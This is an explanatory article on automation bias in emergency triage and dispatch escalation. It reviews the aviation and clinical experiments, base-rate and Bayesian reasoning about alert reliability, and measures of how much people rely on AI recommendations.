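# Automation bias and the influence of AI recommendations on human triage and escalation decisions

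## What triage, escalation and automation bias are

Triage means sorting cases by urgency when staff cannot deal with all of them at once. Emergency departments triage patients, ambulance dispatchers triage calls, and child-protection hotlines, security teams and online platforms triage the reports they receive. Escalation means passing a case to a more senior person, a specialist team or an outside authority such as the police. In all of these settings, software can now suggest how urgent a case is or who should be told about it, while a person usually makes the formal decision.

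Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated cue, or on the absence of one, instead of weighing the other available evidence. Under-reliance, the opposite error, is giving a recommendation less weight than its accuracy warrants. Either error can harm the person whose case is awaiting a decision.

### One patient on a five-level scale

Suppose a 74-year-old woman walks into an American emergency department and tells the triage nurse she has felt sick and exhausted since the previous evening. She has no chest pain. The nurse has a few minutes to judge how long she can safely wait, and will probably use the Emergency Severity Index, a scale that runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5. TTUHSC, a health sciences university in Texas, teaches it as a common method across the United States. The Emergency Nurses Association has owned the scale since 2019, according to its *Emergency Severity Index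 Handbook*.

*Chapter 3. Introduction to the Emergency Severity Index*, from an older government edition of the handbook, reduces the procedure to four questions. The nurse first asks whether the patient is dying, which makes her level 1, and then whether she shouldn't wait, which makes her level 2. If neither applies, the nurse estimates how many resources the patient will need, such as blood tests or a scan. Patients who need several are level 3, those who need one are level 4, and those who need none are level 5. The nurse then checks the patient's vital signs, and worrying ones can move her from level 3 up to level 2.

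The woman is plainly not dying, but it is harder to tell whether she can wait. Nausea and exhaustion at her age may come from a stomach infection or from a heart attack without chest pain. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook 5th Edition* says older patients and children are at higher risk of under-triage, which means being rated less urgent than they are. Over-triage means rating a patient as more urgent than they are, which can delay care for someone else in the waiting room. Experienced nurses disagree about such patients. *Evaluating Large Language Model‐Assisted Emergency Triage* attributes this partly to criteria that leave room for interpretation and partly to habits of thought, such as giving a less urgent rating because the patient seemed stable at first.

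Software can enter this process at several points, the first of which is calculating a risk score. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, a 2026 evaluation at several American sites, describes a system that takes the patient's age, sex, mode of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and existing medical problems. It uses these to compute the probability of three outcomes: critical care (intensive care or death in hospital), emergency surgery, and admission. Designers and managers have already chosen which outcomes count, and staff at the desk make no decisions at this stage.

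The system then turns the probabilities into a suggested level. If the probability of critical care or emergency surgery is above a set threshold, the system suggests level 1 or 2. Otherwise, the probability of admission helps it choose among 3, 4 and 5. The suggestion appears on the nurse's screen within seconds, with a short written explanation. The nurse decides which level to enter, and entering a different level from the one suggested is called an override.

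The level affects how soon a doctor examines the woman and which tests she gets. A clinician formally chooses the next patient, but if a screen sorts the waiting room by level, it already lists one patient first. Software may also monitor her measurements while she waits and prompt the nurse to call a senior doctor. The nurse decides whether to call, and the doctor decides what to do.

Suppose the woman is having a heart attack, but the system suggests level 4. The nurse has noticed that she is grey and sweating, but still enters 4. This is a commission error, which means doing something wrong because the system advised it. Commission errors can also cause over-triage, as when a nurse accepts a mistaken level 2 for a sprained wrist. Suppose instead that the woman's blood pressure falls in plain view while she waits, but no alert appears and the nurse calls nobody. This is an omission error,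 which means failing to act on a problem because the system did not flag it.

### The cockpit experiments

These terms come from aviation. In the 1990s, aircraft computers were taking over fault detection and diagnosis, as well as much of the flying. Psychologists including Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, working with NASA's Ames Research Center, studied how this affected pilots' judgement. Their paper *Automation Bias* (1998) defined the bias as omission and commission errors that come from using "automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental short cut.

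*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 simulation by Mosier and colleagues in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots using the automated checklist shut it down, compared with one quarter of those using a traditional checklist. In later simulated flights, the crew alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, although the experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

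People also miss events when no computer is helping them, so blaming automation for omission errors requires knowing how many people would have missed the same events unaided. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick made this comparison in an experiment published in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes what is evidently the same study, with the same number of participants and matching error rates.

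Eighty undergraduates each completed eight trials of a little over eight minutes on a desktop flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol aligned with a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a particular button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 such events. Half the students also had an automated monitoring aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding. The aid failed to announce six of the events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The experimenters had warned these students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always accurate, so the students knew which to rely on if they conflicted.

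| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 on which the aid was silent | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses, of the 88 events with a correct prompt in the aided group | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events that it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 per cent. (The discussion in Skitka's report gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65 per cent, but her average implies 59.) The aided students also followed 65 per cent of the wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

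The bottom rows of the table show that the aid helped overall. Students who had it gave about eleven more correct responses than those without it on the 88 events that it announced correctly, and about six fewer on the other twelve. If the students had behaved the same way with an aid that erred on roughly one event in five, the gain would have disappeared.

Skitka and her colleagues favoured the explanation that the students followed the aid to save effort, since people skip the work of checking when a cue offers an answer. A rival explanation, which Jovchevski and colleagues trace through Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), is overtrust, meaning more trust than the system's abilities justify. The experiment offers some support for each. The students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing about 82 per cent when the true figure was 94,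 yet they still followed most of its false instructions. But the students who most believed that the aid made them more accurate, or that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map, made more errors of both kinds. These correlations come from a questionnaire filled in at the end, and the effect could run in either direction.

In a follow-up experiment in the same report, Skitka had 144 students do the task alone or in pairs. On average they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a partner made no significant difference to either figure, contrary to the common assumption that a second person will catch the machine's mistakes. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction, or telling students in training that they must verify, also made no significant difference. Teaching them about automation bias reduced commission errors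 to 2.59, from 3.84 under the ordinary training, but did not reduce omission errors. Alberdi et al. (2009) later objected to the term "over-reliance" on related grounds, arguing that it hides several different causes and steers organisations towards training and new procedures, which address only some of them.

The participants were students earning course credit. They had two five-minute practice runs, and their task was to notice a signal and press the matching button, with no lives at stake. A triage nurse has years of practice, which ought to make her harder to mislead. But unlike the students, she has no gauge that she knows to be infallible. Her contrary evidence is skin colour, a pulse rate and a patient's account that may leave things out, which are much easier to explain away. The figures of 41 and 65 per cent are therefore no guide to error rates in hospitals, though the comparison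 behind the 41 per cent figure is more reliable because both groups faced the same events. Professional skill does not seem to be a full defence. The pilots in the simulators were professionals, and Jovchevski and colleagues note that in the 1998 study the more experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors.

### Complacency, and weak and strong bias

Researchers often mention automation bias together with automation complacency, in which people monitor a task less closely when a machine controls it and so detect fewer malfunctions than when they control it by hand. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency arises when several tasks compete for attention. Automation bias concerns the decision itself, meaning what someone does or fails to do when an aid is imperfect. Researchers disagree about how to classify omission errors. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation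 Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, put incorrect advice under automation bias and missing advice under complacency, whereas Mosier and colleagues' definition of automation bias covers both. A nurse who waits for an alert that never comes is therefore complacent by Wickens and Clegg's classification but shows automation bias by Mosier's.

Jovchevski and colleagues, writing in *Philosophy & Technology*, distinguish weak from strong automation bias by how a person handles contrary evidence. In weak automation bias, she follows the system's cue without consulting evidence that was readily accessible. In strong automation bias, she has taken in the contrary evidence and follows the cue anyway. For example, a nurse shows weak bias if she accepts level 4 without looking at the monitor, and strong bias if she reads the monitor, thinks "this is a 2" and still enters 4. They treat weak bias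 as a kind of negligence and concede that it overlaps with complacency. They regard strong bias as deference, in which the operator treats the system's judgement as more authoritative than her own simply because of where it comes from.

The distinction matters for remedies, since a prompt to look at the monitor does nothing for a nurse who has already looked.

For the weak form, Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated system. In the simpler cases, wrong computer advice raised commission errors by 65.8 per cent compared with no advice, partly because the students looked up less of the information that would have exposed the mistake. Their main example of the strong form is a study by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with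 an AI system's estimate. In 67 of 560 cases, the experts gave up their own assessment for a recommendation that contradicted it. This made 29 estimates better and 38 worse. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38, about 7 per cent of all cases, as automation bias.

A reviewer of their article objected that nobody had controlled for how confident the pathologists were. An expert who is unsure of her own estimate and has seen the system do well may be rational to defer, and if all such cases are excluded, there may be little strong bias left. The reply was that a person's confidence does not settle whether her trust fits the system's abilities. In a hypothetical example, a loan officer is unsure about an applicant with an irregular income and defers to a scoring system, although he knows that its data contain few such people. His self-doubt does not excuse him, because he had a specific reason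 to doubt the system in this case.

They also cite a trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues. Among players who had judged for themselves that a partner was very unlikely to cooperate, 6 per cent cooperated with that partner without advice, and 44 per cent did so when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged it. The same advice from a human expert had no significant effect. This is better evidence of deference to a source than the pathology study, though a game between strangers is very different from clinical work.

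### Following advice that turns out wrong

The loan officer's decision is an example of automation bias because of what he knew when he made it. If the applicant had later defaulted, his deference would have been lucky but just as poorly founded. The 38 harmful changes in the pathology study are weaker evidence of bias because they were classified by their outcomes. The same readiness to defer also produced the 29 improvements, and the pathologists could not tell beforehand which group a slide belonged to. The excess of harmful changes over improvements is a reason to suspect that they deferred too readily overall, but it does not make any one of the 38 decisions biased.

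Suppose a triage system suggests the right level for 94 patients in every 100, and a nurse has nothing else to go on. She does best to accept every suggestion, and the six errors that result are not automation bias, because she had no evidence against the suggestions. The students in Skitka's experiment had an aid whose instructions were right equally often, but they also had gauges that they knew to be infallible, so following the aid's wrong instructions was bias. Jovchevski and colleagues make this condition part of the concept, requiring contrary evidence that someone with the right training could recognise with reasonable effort. They look for the fault in the institution, and do not call it automation bias, when an impossible workload puts the evidence out of reach or when staff comply because disagreement could damage their careers.

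To judge the nurse's decision about the woman in the waiting room, one would have to know what the nurse could see at the time and how often the system is right about patients who present similarly. Knowing that the nurse entered the suggested 4 and that the woman was having a heart attack is not enough.

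## How much weight a recommendation deserves

How often a system is right about similar cases depends on how common the condition is, as well as on the software. For example, a hypothetical ambulance dispatch centre takes 10,000 calls, of which 100 (1 per cent) are critical. Software shows the dispatcher a flag on any call it classes as critical. The dispatcher then decides whether to escalate each call to the emergency doctor on duty.

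The software flags 85 per cent of critical calls (its sensitivity) and leaves 97 per cent of non-critical calls unflagged (its specificity).

| | Critical | Not critical | All calls | Share critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 85 | 297 | 382 | 22% |
| Not flagged | 15 | 9,603 | 9,618 | 0.16% |
| All calls | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 | 1% |

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that truly have the condition, here 85 of 382, or about 22 per cent. Nearly four flags in five are false alarms because, although the software wrongly flags only 3 per cent of non-critical calls, there are 99 such calls for every critical one. About one in 640 unflagged calls is critical.

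Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the same results without counting calls. The base rate is the share of all calls that are critical.

P(critical, if flagged) = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)] = 0.0085 ÷ (0.0085 + 0.0297) ≈ 22%

P(critical, if not flagged) = [(1 − sensitivity) × base rate] ÷ [(1 − sensitivity) × base rate + specificity × (1 − base rate)] = 0.0015 ÷ (0.0015 + 0.9603) ≈ 0.16%

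People often neglect the base rate. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of breast cancer screening with a sensitivity of 80 per cent, a specificity of 90 per cent and a base rate of 1 per cent. Only about 7 per cent of women with one positive test have cancer, but even physicians sometimes give the sensitivity as the probability of cancer. A dispatcher who made the same mistake would think a flagged call was 85 per cent likely to be critical, nearly four times the true figure.

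The positive predictive value also varies from place to place with the share of calls that are critical. If 5 per cent of calls were critical, a flag from the same software would be right about 60 per cent of the time. Overall accuracy is a poor guide when critical cases are rare. The software classifies 97 per cent of the 10,000 calls correctly, but a system that never flagged anything would be right for 99 per cent of them.

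### When to escalate

A flag that is probably false can still be worth acting on. Suppose that p is the probability that a call is critical. Escalating it costs something if the call turns out not to be critical, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × the cost of a false escalation. Leaving it has an expected cost of p × the cost of a miss. Escalation is the cheaper choice when p is above this threshold:

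threshold = cost of a false escalation ÷ (cost of a false escalation + cost of a miss)

If a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false escalation, escalation is justified when the chance that a call needs it exceeds 1 ÷ 51, or about 2 per cent. For flagged calls that chance is 22 per cent. If each false escalation counts as one unit of harm, escalating all 382 flagged calls causes 297 units, while escalating none causes 85 × 50 = 4,250. Escalating all 9,618 unflagged calls, however, would cause 9,603 units of harm and prevent only 750.

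At this threshold, the dispatcher who takes a flag to be 85 per cent reliable makes the right decision despite a badly wrong belief. If a miss were only three times as bad as a false escalation, the threshold would be 25 per cent, and a flag alone would no longer justify escalation, although she would still think it did. Two dispatchers can also agree on the probability but disagree about escalating because they weigh the harms differently, which is not a bias in either of them. The harms also vary, since a false escalation is worse on a night when the only doctor on duty has other patients waiting.

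### When to override

The dispatcher usually has evidence of her own. A likelihood ratio measures the strength of that evidence as how many times more common it is in critical calls than in others. If she hears laboured breathing in the background, and this is audible in 40 per cent of critical calls and 2 per cent of others, the likelihood ratio is 20.

To combine this with the software's output, she multiplies the odds (the probability that a call is critical divided by the probability that it is not) by the likelihood ratio. For an unflagged call, the odds are 15 to 9,603. Multiplying by 20 gives odds of 300 to 9,603, a probability of about 3 per cent. This is above the 2 per cent threshold, so she should override the software and escalate. Counting calls gives the same answer. Laboured breathing is audible in 6 of the 15 critical calls that the software missed and in about 192 of the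 9,603 other unflagged calls, so 6 of the roughly 198 unflagged calls with laboured breathing are critical, which is 3 per cent.

When the system has not flagged a call, a dispatcher needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 13 to reach the threshold for escalation, whereas a ratio of 2 would be enough without the software. So a dispatcher who hears evidence with a ratio of 5 should escalate if she is working alone, but not if a system this accurate has left the call unflagged. This complicates Jovchevski and colleagues' idea of strong automation bias, because deferring to the system despite contrary evidence is a mistake only if that evidence was strong enough to outweigh the system's recommendation. To dismiss a flag, she would need evidence that is about 14 times as common in non-critical calls as in critical ones.

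All of this assumes that the two sources of evidence are conditionally independent. Among critical calls, laboured breathing must be as common in those the software missed as in those it flagged, and the same must hold among non-critical calls. That is plausible if the software works from a transcript of the caller's words. If it also analyses background sound, it has probably already flagged most of the critical calls in which the breathing is audible, and a dispatcher who treats the breathing as new evidence would be counting it twice. If only 2 of the 15 missed calls have laboured breathing, along with 150 of the unflagged non-critical calls, the probability that an unflagged call with laboured breathing is critical is 1.3 per cent, and the override is no longer justified.

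*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) compares the judgements of 227 radiologists, who assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI system's predictions, with those of a Bayesian who combined the evidence correctly. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own information, which the paper calls automation neglect. It calls the opposite error, giving the AI too much weight, automation bias. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both drew on the same image.

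The AI's predictions were more accurate than those of 78 per cent of the radiologists, but seeing them did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. Their performance improved when the AI was confident and worsened when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that automation neglect alone could not have caused the harm, since a person who underweights good advice still gains something from it. People who wrongly treat the advice as independent of their own information can do worse than they would without it. The study measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five specialists, because most of the conditions have no definitive test.

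### Measuring the influence of advice

Estimating a person's weights in this way takes a large experiment. A simpler measure, the weight of advice, needs only a first judgement, the advice and a final judgement:

weight of advice = (final judgement − first judgement) ÷ (advice − first judgement)

Suppose a triage nurse first rates a patient at level 2, the system suggests level 4, and she enters level 3. She has moved half the distance to the suggestion, so the weight of advice is 0.5. Staying at level 2 would have given 0, entering level 4 would have given 1, and moving away from the advice to level 1 would have given −0.5. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) prints the formula with absolute values, which would turn that −0.5 into 0.5 and make her look persuaded.

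The measure suits a five-level scale only moderately well. It is undefined when the first judgement and the advice agree, and when they are one level apart the nurse cannot move partway towards the advice. It also treats all steps as equal, although on the Emergency Severity Index the step from 2 to 3 separates patients who shouldn't wait from those who can. An average of 0.5 could mean that every nurse compromised, or that half adopted the advice and half ignored it.

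The weight of advice also doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. Researchers need to know the right answer to do that. When the person and the system disagree at first and one of them is right, there are four possible results.

| First judgement | Recommendation | Final decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Harmful switch |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct override |
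| Wrong | Right | Right | Helpful switch |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Mistaken override |

Von Felten and colleagues use two ratios based on these results. Relative self-reliance is the number of correct overrides divided by the total number of correct overrides and harmful switches. Relative AI reliance is the number of helpful switches divided by the total number of helpful switches and mistaken overrides. A perfect score on each is 1. Both ratios leave out cases in which the person's first judgement matched the recommendation, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the system or held the same view already.

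Many studies report only how often the final decision matched the recommendation, which can be high even when the system had no influence. Campagner and colleagues reanalysed one experiment in which 12 radiologists assessed knee scans and another in which 7 orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures on X-rays. Final decisions matched the AI's advice 71 per cent of the time for the knee scans and 72 per cent for the X-rays. The participants had recorded a judgement before seeing the advice, so Campagner and colleagues could calculate how much the participants' agreement with the AI, corrected for chance, rose afterwards. It rose by 0.27 for the X-rays and not at all for the knee scans.

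Unaided, the radiologists were right about 79 per cent of the time and the simulated AI 80 per cent. If their errors were unrelated, they would have agreed on about 67 per cent of scans without seeing each other's answers. There was also a good deal of under-reliance that was not visible in the agreement rate, because the radiologists mostly kept their own answer when they were wrong and the AI was right. The X-ray experiment had only 12 images, so its exact figures deserve less confidence than the contrast between the two.

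### Judging reliance by what the person could know

Even the two ratios depend on whether the person or the AI turned out to be right. Von Felten and colleagues' own experiment shows how this can mislead. They asked 46 laypeople to decide from a list of symptoms whether a patient had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, and then showed them advice from one of two AI models. One model was trained on equal numbers of cases of the three diseases, while the other was trained mostly on dengue cases and suggested dengue too often. Half of the advice from each model was wrong. Average relative AI reliance was 0.55 with the balanced model and 0.12 with the unbalanced one.

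Von Felten and colleagues interpret the drop as a failure to use advice that was often correct. But they had told participants that dengue was very rare in Europe, with only six locally acquired cases reported. A participant who took that seriously had good reason to reject a suggestion of dengue, but the measure counted the rejection as a mistake whenever the fictional patient had the disease.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) objects to outcome-based definitions in general. It defines a person's level of reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own. The appropriate level is the level a rational decision-maker would reach with the same information. Anything above it is over-reliance and anything below it is under-reliance, whether or not a particular recommendation is right.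 For the nurse who has only a 94-per-cent-accurate system to go on, the appropriate level is 100 per cent. Under the ratios above, her following the system would still count as a harmful switch whenever the system was wrong and her own guess was right.

Guo and colleagues also distinguish two ways of losing accuracy. Suppose that a dispatcher and her software disagree about 100 calls, and that, given the information available, the software is more likely to be right on 60 of them. A dispatcher who follows it on 90 calls relies on it too much, and the accuracy she loses as a result is reliance loss. Another dispatcher follows it on exactly 60 calls but chooses many of the wrong ones. She relies on it the right amount, so all of her loss is what Guo and colleagues call discrimination loss. They measure both losses by their effect on the outcome, so following the software when it is only slightly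 less likely to be right adds little to the loss.

They applied this to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. The participants followed the AI too often, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. Telling them to trust the AI less would therefore have helped much less than showing them where it tended to fail.

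Campagner and colleagues criticise Guo and colleagues' measure for ignoring whether people reject wrong advice. The level of reliance alone does ignore this, but discrimination loss accounts for it. A more practical problem is that the measure requires working out what a rational person would have done. This takes a record of each person's first judgement and enough similar cases to estimate whether the person or the AI was likely to be right, and few triage desks collect either.

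### Compliance with alarms and reliance on silence

A dispatcher who escalated no calls, flagged or not, would still agree with the software on 9,618 of the 10,000 calls, or 96 per cent. The figure is so high because it combines compliance, which means acting when an alarm appears, with reliance, which here has a narrower sense than before and means not acting when there is no alarm. This dispatcher relies on the software completely but never complies with it. Complying with a false alarm leads to a commission error, and relying on the software when it misses an event leads to an omission error.

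*A Compliance–Reactance Framework for Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction* defines compliance as people taking a necessary action more often with the warning system than without it. By this definition, a dispatcher who would have escalated the call anyway is not complying. If the system makes the necessary action less likely, the paper calls the response reactance.

*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) measured compliance and reliance separately. Eighty students decided whether products were faulty by judging the lengths of bars on a screen, first alone and then with an aid that showed a red cue for "sort out" or a green one for "pass". Half had a good aid, whose red and green cues were each right 90 per cent of the time, and half had a poor one, whose cues were each right 70 per cent of the time. Wiczorek and Meyer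 calculated how much evidence of a fault each student needed before rejecting a product. They defined compliance as how much a red cue lowered that requirement and reliance as how much a green cue raised it.

They also scored how well each student told faulty products from intact ones, on a scale where 0 is guessing. Unaided students averaged 1.8. Alone, the good aid would have scored 2.6 and the poor aid 1.05. Students with the good aid gave it too little weight and reached only 2.0, which was not significantly better than working unaided. Telling them after each decision whether they were right raised this to 2.5. Students with the poor aid gave it too much weight and scored 1.6, worse than if they had ignored it, and feedback made no difference.

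Students who trusted the aid more after training relied more on its green cues but did not comply more with its red ones. This suggests the two responses have partly different causes, although they were about equally strong on average. Half of the products in the experiment were faulty, so red and green cues deserved equal weight. They do not in the dispatch example, where an unflagged call is almost certainly not critical but a flag is usually false.

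Frequent false flags might make a dispatcher less likely to act on a flag, while she still trusts the system when it flags nothing. Driving research is divided on the first effect. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers complied less with collision warnings that were prone to false alarms, and others in which compliance stayed about the same.

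### A simulation of reliance and error in nursing

A hospital choosing software would like to know how accurate it has to be before inexperienced staff can use it safely. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, offers an answer based on a simulation, published in the journal *JMIR Nursing*. The inputs are the AI's accuracy (A, from 0 to 1), the nurse's experience (E, in years divided by ten) and the complexity of the task (C, which is 0, 0.5 or 1). Without the small random terms, the equations are:

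reliance = 0.471 + 0.201A − 0.20E + 0.20C + 0.10AE + 0.10AC

error = reliance × (1 − A)

Reliance here means the probability that the nurse follows the AI. For a nurse with no experience, a highly complex task and an AI that is right 70 per cent of the time, reliance is 0.88 and the error rate is 26 per cent. Tajima also calculates the AI accuracy needed for a given error rate. Keeping errors below 10 per cent would require 89 per cent accuracy for this nurse and 81 per cent for a nurse with ten years' experience and a simple task.

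Tajima fitted only two of the six coefficients, 0.471 and 0.201, to data and chose the other four from theory and earlier research. The data were nine averages from three online experiments in which 3,502 laypeople predicted, with a computer model's help, whether speed-daters would want to meet again. Tajima read seven of the averages off published graphs by eye. All nine have the same values for experience (0) and complexity (0.5), so they can't be used to estimate the effect of either.

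The nine points also do not firmly establish the effect of accuracy. Separate fits to each experiment give coefficients of A of 0.023, 0.037 and 0.158. The combined coefficient of 0.201 is larger than all three, so it cannot be an average of them, although Tajima describes it as a weighted aggregate. Part of the combined effect must come from differences between the experiments, since the one with the lowest average AI accuracy also had the lowest overall reliance. The data also consist of agreement or switch rates, and agreement rates include participants who would have given the same answer without the AI.

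Tajima acknowledges that the thresholds are illustrative and recommends comparing them across types of nurse and task instead of using the exact figures. But those comparisons also depend on the assumed coefficients. Novices need a more accurate AI in the model because Tajima assumed that they follow it more. Some outside evidence supports this, including a study of 223 physicians and nurses in which those with longer experience made more accurate diagnoses, but the nine points add nothing to that evidence.

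The threshold of 0.89 has a narrow 95 per cent interval, from 0.88 to 0.90, because of the model's error equation. In the model, an AI with an accuracy of 0.90 can't cause an error rate above 10 per cent, even if people always follow it. The model assumes that novices nearly always do, so their threshold has to be just below 0.90.

The error equation also implies that a nurse who ignored the AI would never make a mistake. Tajima therefore tests a second version that adds the nurse's own errors. If a novice working alone is right 60 per cent of the time, the threshold for a complex task rises only to 0.92, because she almost always follows the AI. If an experienced nurse with a simple task is right 70 per cent of the time or less on her own, however, no AI is accurate enough to bring errors below 10 per cent.

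Neither version distinguishes a missed emergency from a false alarm or accounts for how rare emergencies are. In the dispatch example, software that never flagged a call would miss all 100 critical calls and still have an accuracy of 0.99, which is higher than any threshold Tajima reports.

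## How a wrong recommendation pulls judgement towards it

In Tajima's equations, a nurse is equally likely to follow the AI whether it is right or wrong about a patient. Real nurses also have their own evidence, so they ought to follow wrong advice less often than right advice. To measure the difference, researchers either choose recommendations they know are wrong and show them to people, or compare people's judgements before and after advice of mixed quality.

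### From a displayed answer to a changed judgement

Suppose the screen already shows level 4 when the nurse first sees the 74-year-old woman with nausea and exhaustion. One account begins with anchoring, the tendency for later estimates to stay close to the first figure seen. The nurse asks whether 4 is about right instead of asking how urgent the woman's condition is. She notices what fits a 4, such as the absence of chest pain, and explains away what doesn't. Once she has enough support for a 4, she stops looking and never asks when the sweating began.

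Anchoring has the best evidence of these steps. In Tversky and Kahneman's work of 1974, as Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, describe it, even an irrelevant figure pulled people's estimates towards it. A recommendation usually carries information, however, so moving towards it can be sensible. If a person's errors and the advice's errors are independent, and neither tends to be too high or too low, the best weight to give the advice is:

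weight of advice = (own typical error)² ÷ [(own typical error)² + (typical error of the advice)²]

If a person's estimates are typically off by 15 points and the advice they get is typically off by 10, they should move 69 per cent of the way towards the advice. If both are equally accurate, they should move halfway. A person who moves towards an AI's figure has therefore been influenced by it, but is not necessarily biased.

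Varying when the advice appears avoids this problem, because the advice contains the same information whether it arrives early or late. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, reports that clinicians deferred more to a language model when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement. The researchers saw the same pattern in laypeople but had not expected it to be so clear in experienced clinicians.

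The idea that people then search for confirming evidence is mostly inference. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, describes confirmation bias as a contributor to misplaced reliance. But confirmation bias favours what a person already believes, so a nurse who suspects a heart attack before she looks at the screen should be inclined to dismiss the 4. The bias would lead her to look for support for the 4 only if she had no firm view when it appeared. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a small study that tracked the eyes of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service and reports that their gaze patterns changed only when the AI's prompts were wrong. This shows that a wrong prompt can alter a search, but not that the readers were looking for support for it.

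The evidence for stopping early is more direct. The medical students in the prescribing experiment described earlier looked up less of the information that would have exposed the computer's mistake. This fits the effort-saving explanation that Skitka and colleagues favoured for their flight-simulator results.

People may stop earlier when checking takes more effort. Romeo and Conti report from an earlier review that undue trust becomes more likely as a system's output gets harder to verify. Sánchez offers the same idea as an untested hypothesis for why AI helps doctors detect growths in mammograms and colonoscopies. The doctor can check a spot marked by the software at a glance, while checking a suggested diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one unaided. If the hypothesis is right, a suggested triage level is closer to the diagnosis, since the nurse can confirm it only by triaging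 the patient herself.

### When experimenters plant the errors

The best-known experiment of this kind in medicine is a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. Beside each image they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI, but the researchers had chosen it themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

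| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The readers had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the table does not show how they would have done alone. The 60-point gap for inexperienced readers combines the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If they would have rated 60 per cent correctly without advice, for example, the wrong suggestions lowered their score by 40 points. Each reader's two scores also come from different mammograms, and the 12 with wrong suggestions may have been harder.

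*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a more recent randomised trial, which ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional resources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors were offered the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

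Assessors who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the reasoning in each case. Scores averaged 84.9 per cent with unaltered advice and 73.3 per cent with the planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95 per cent interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1 per cent with the errors.

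The course did not make these doctors immune to bad advice. Sánchez notes that the trial cannot show whether the course helped, because no untrained doctors took part. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so, as with the mammograms, the difference between the groups combines the benefit of good advice in one with the harm of bad advice in the other. A doctor who ignored every recommendation would have missed the benefit without showing any automation bias.

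To separate the benefits of AI advice from its harms, a study must also measure accuracy without advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that included this baseline. Wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below it. Correct ones raised the probability of an accurate decision "by a factor of ten", according to the article. A tenfold rise in probability is possible only if unaided accuracy was 10 per cent or less, so the figure is probably an odds ratio. If unaided accuracy were 50 per cent, for instance, multiplying the odds by ten would raise it to 91 per cent.

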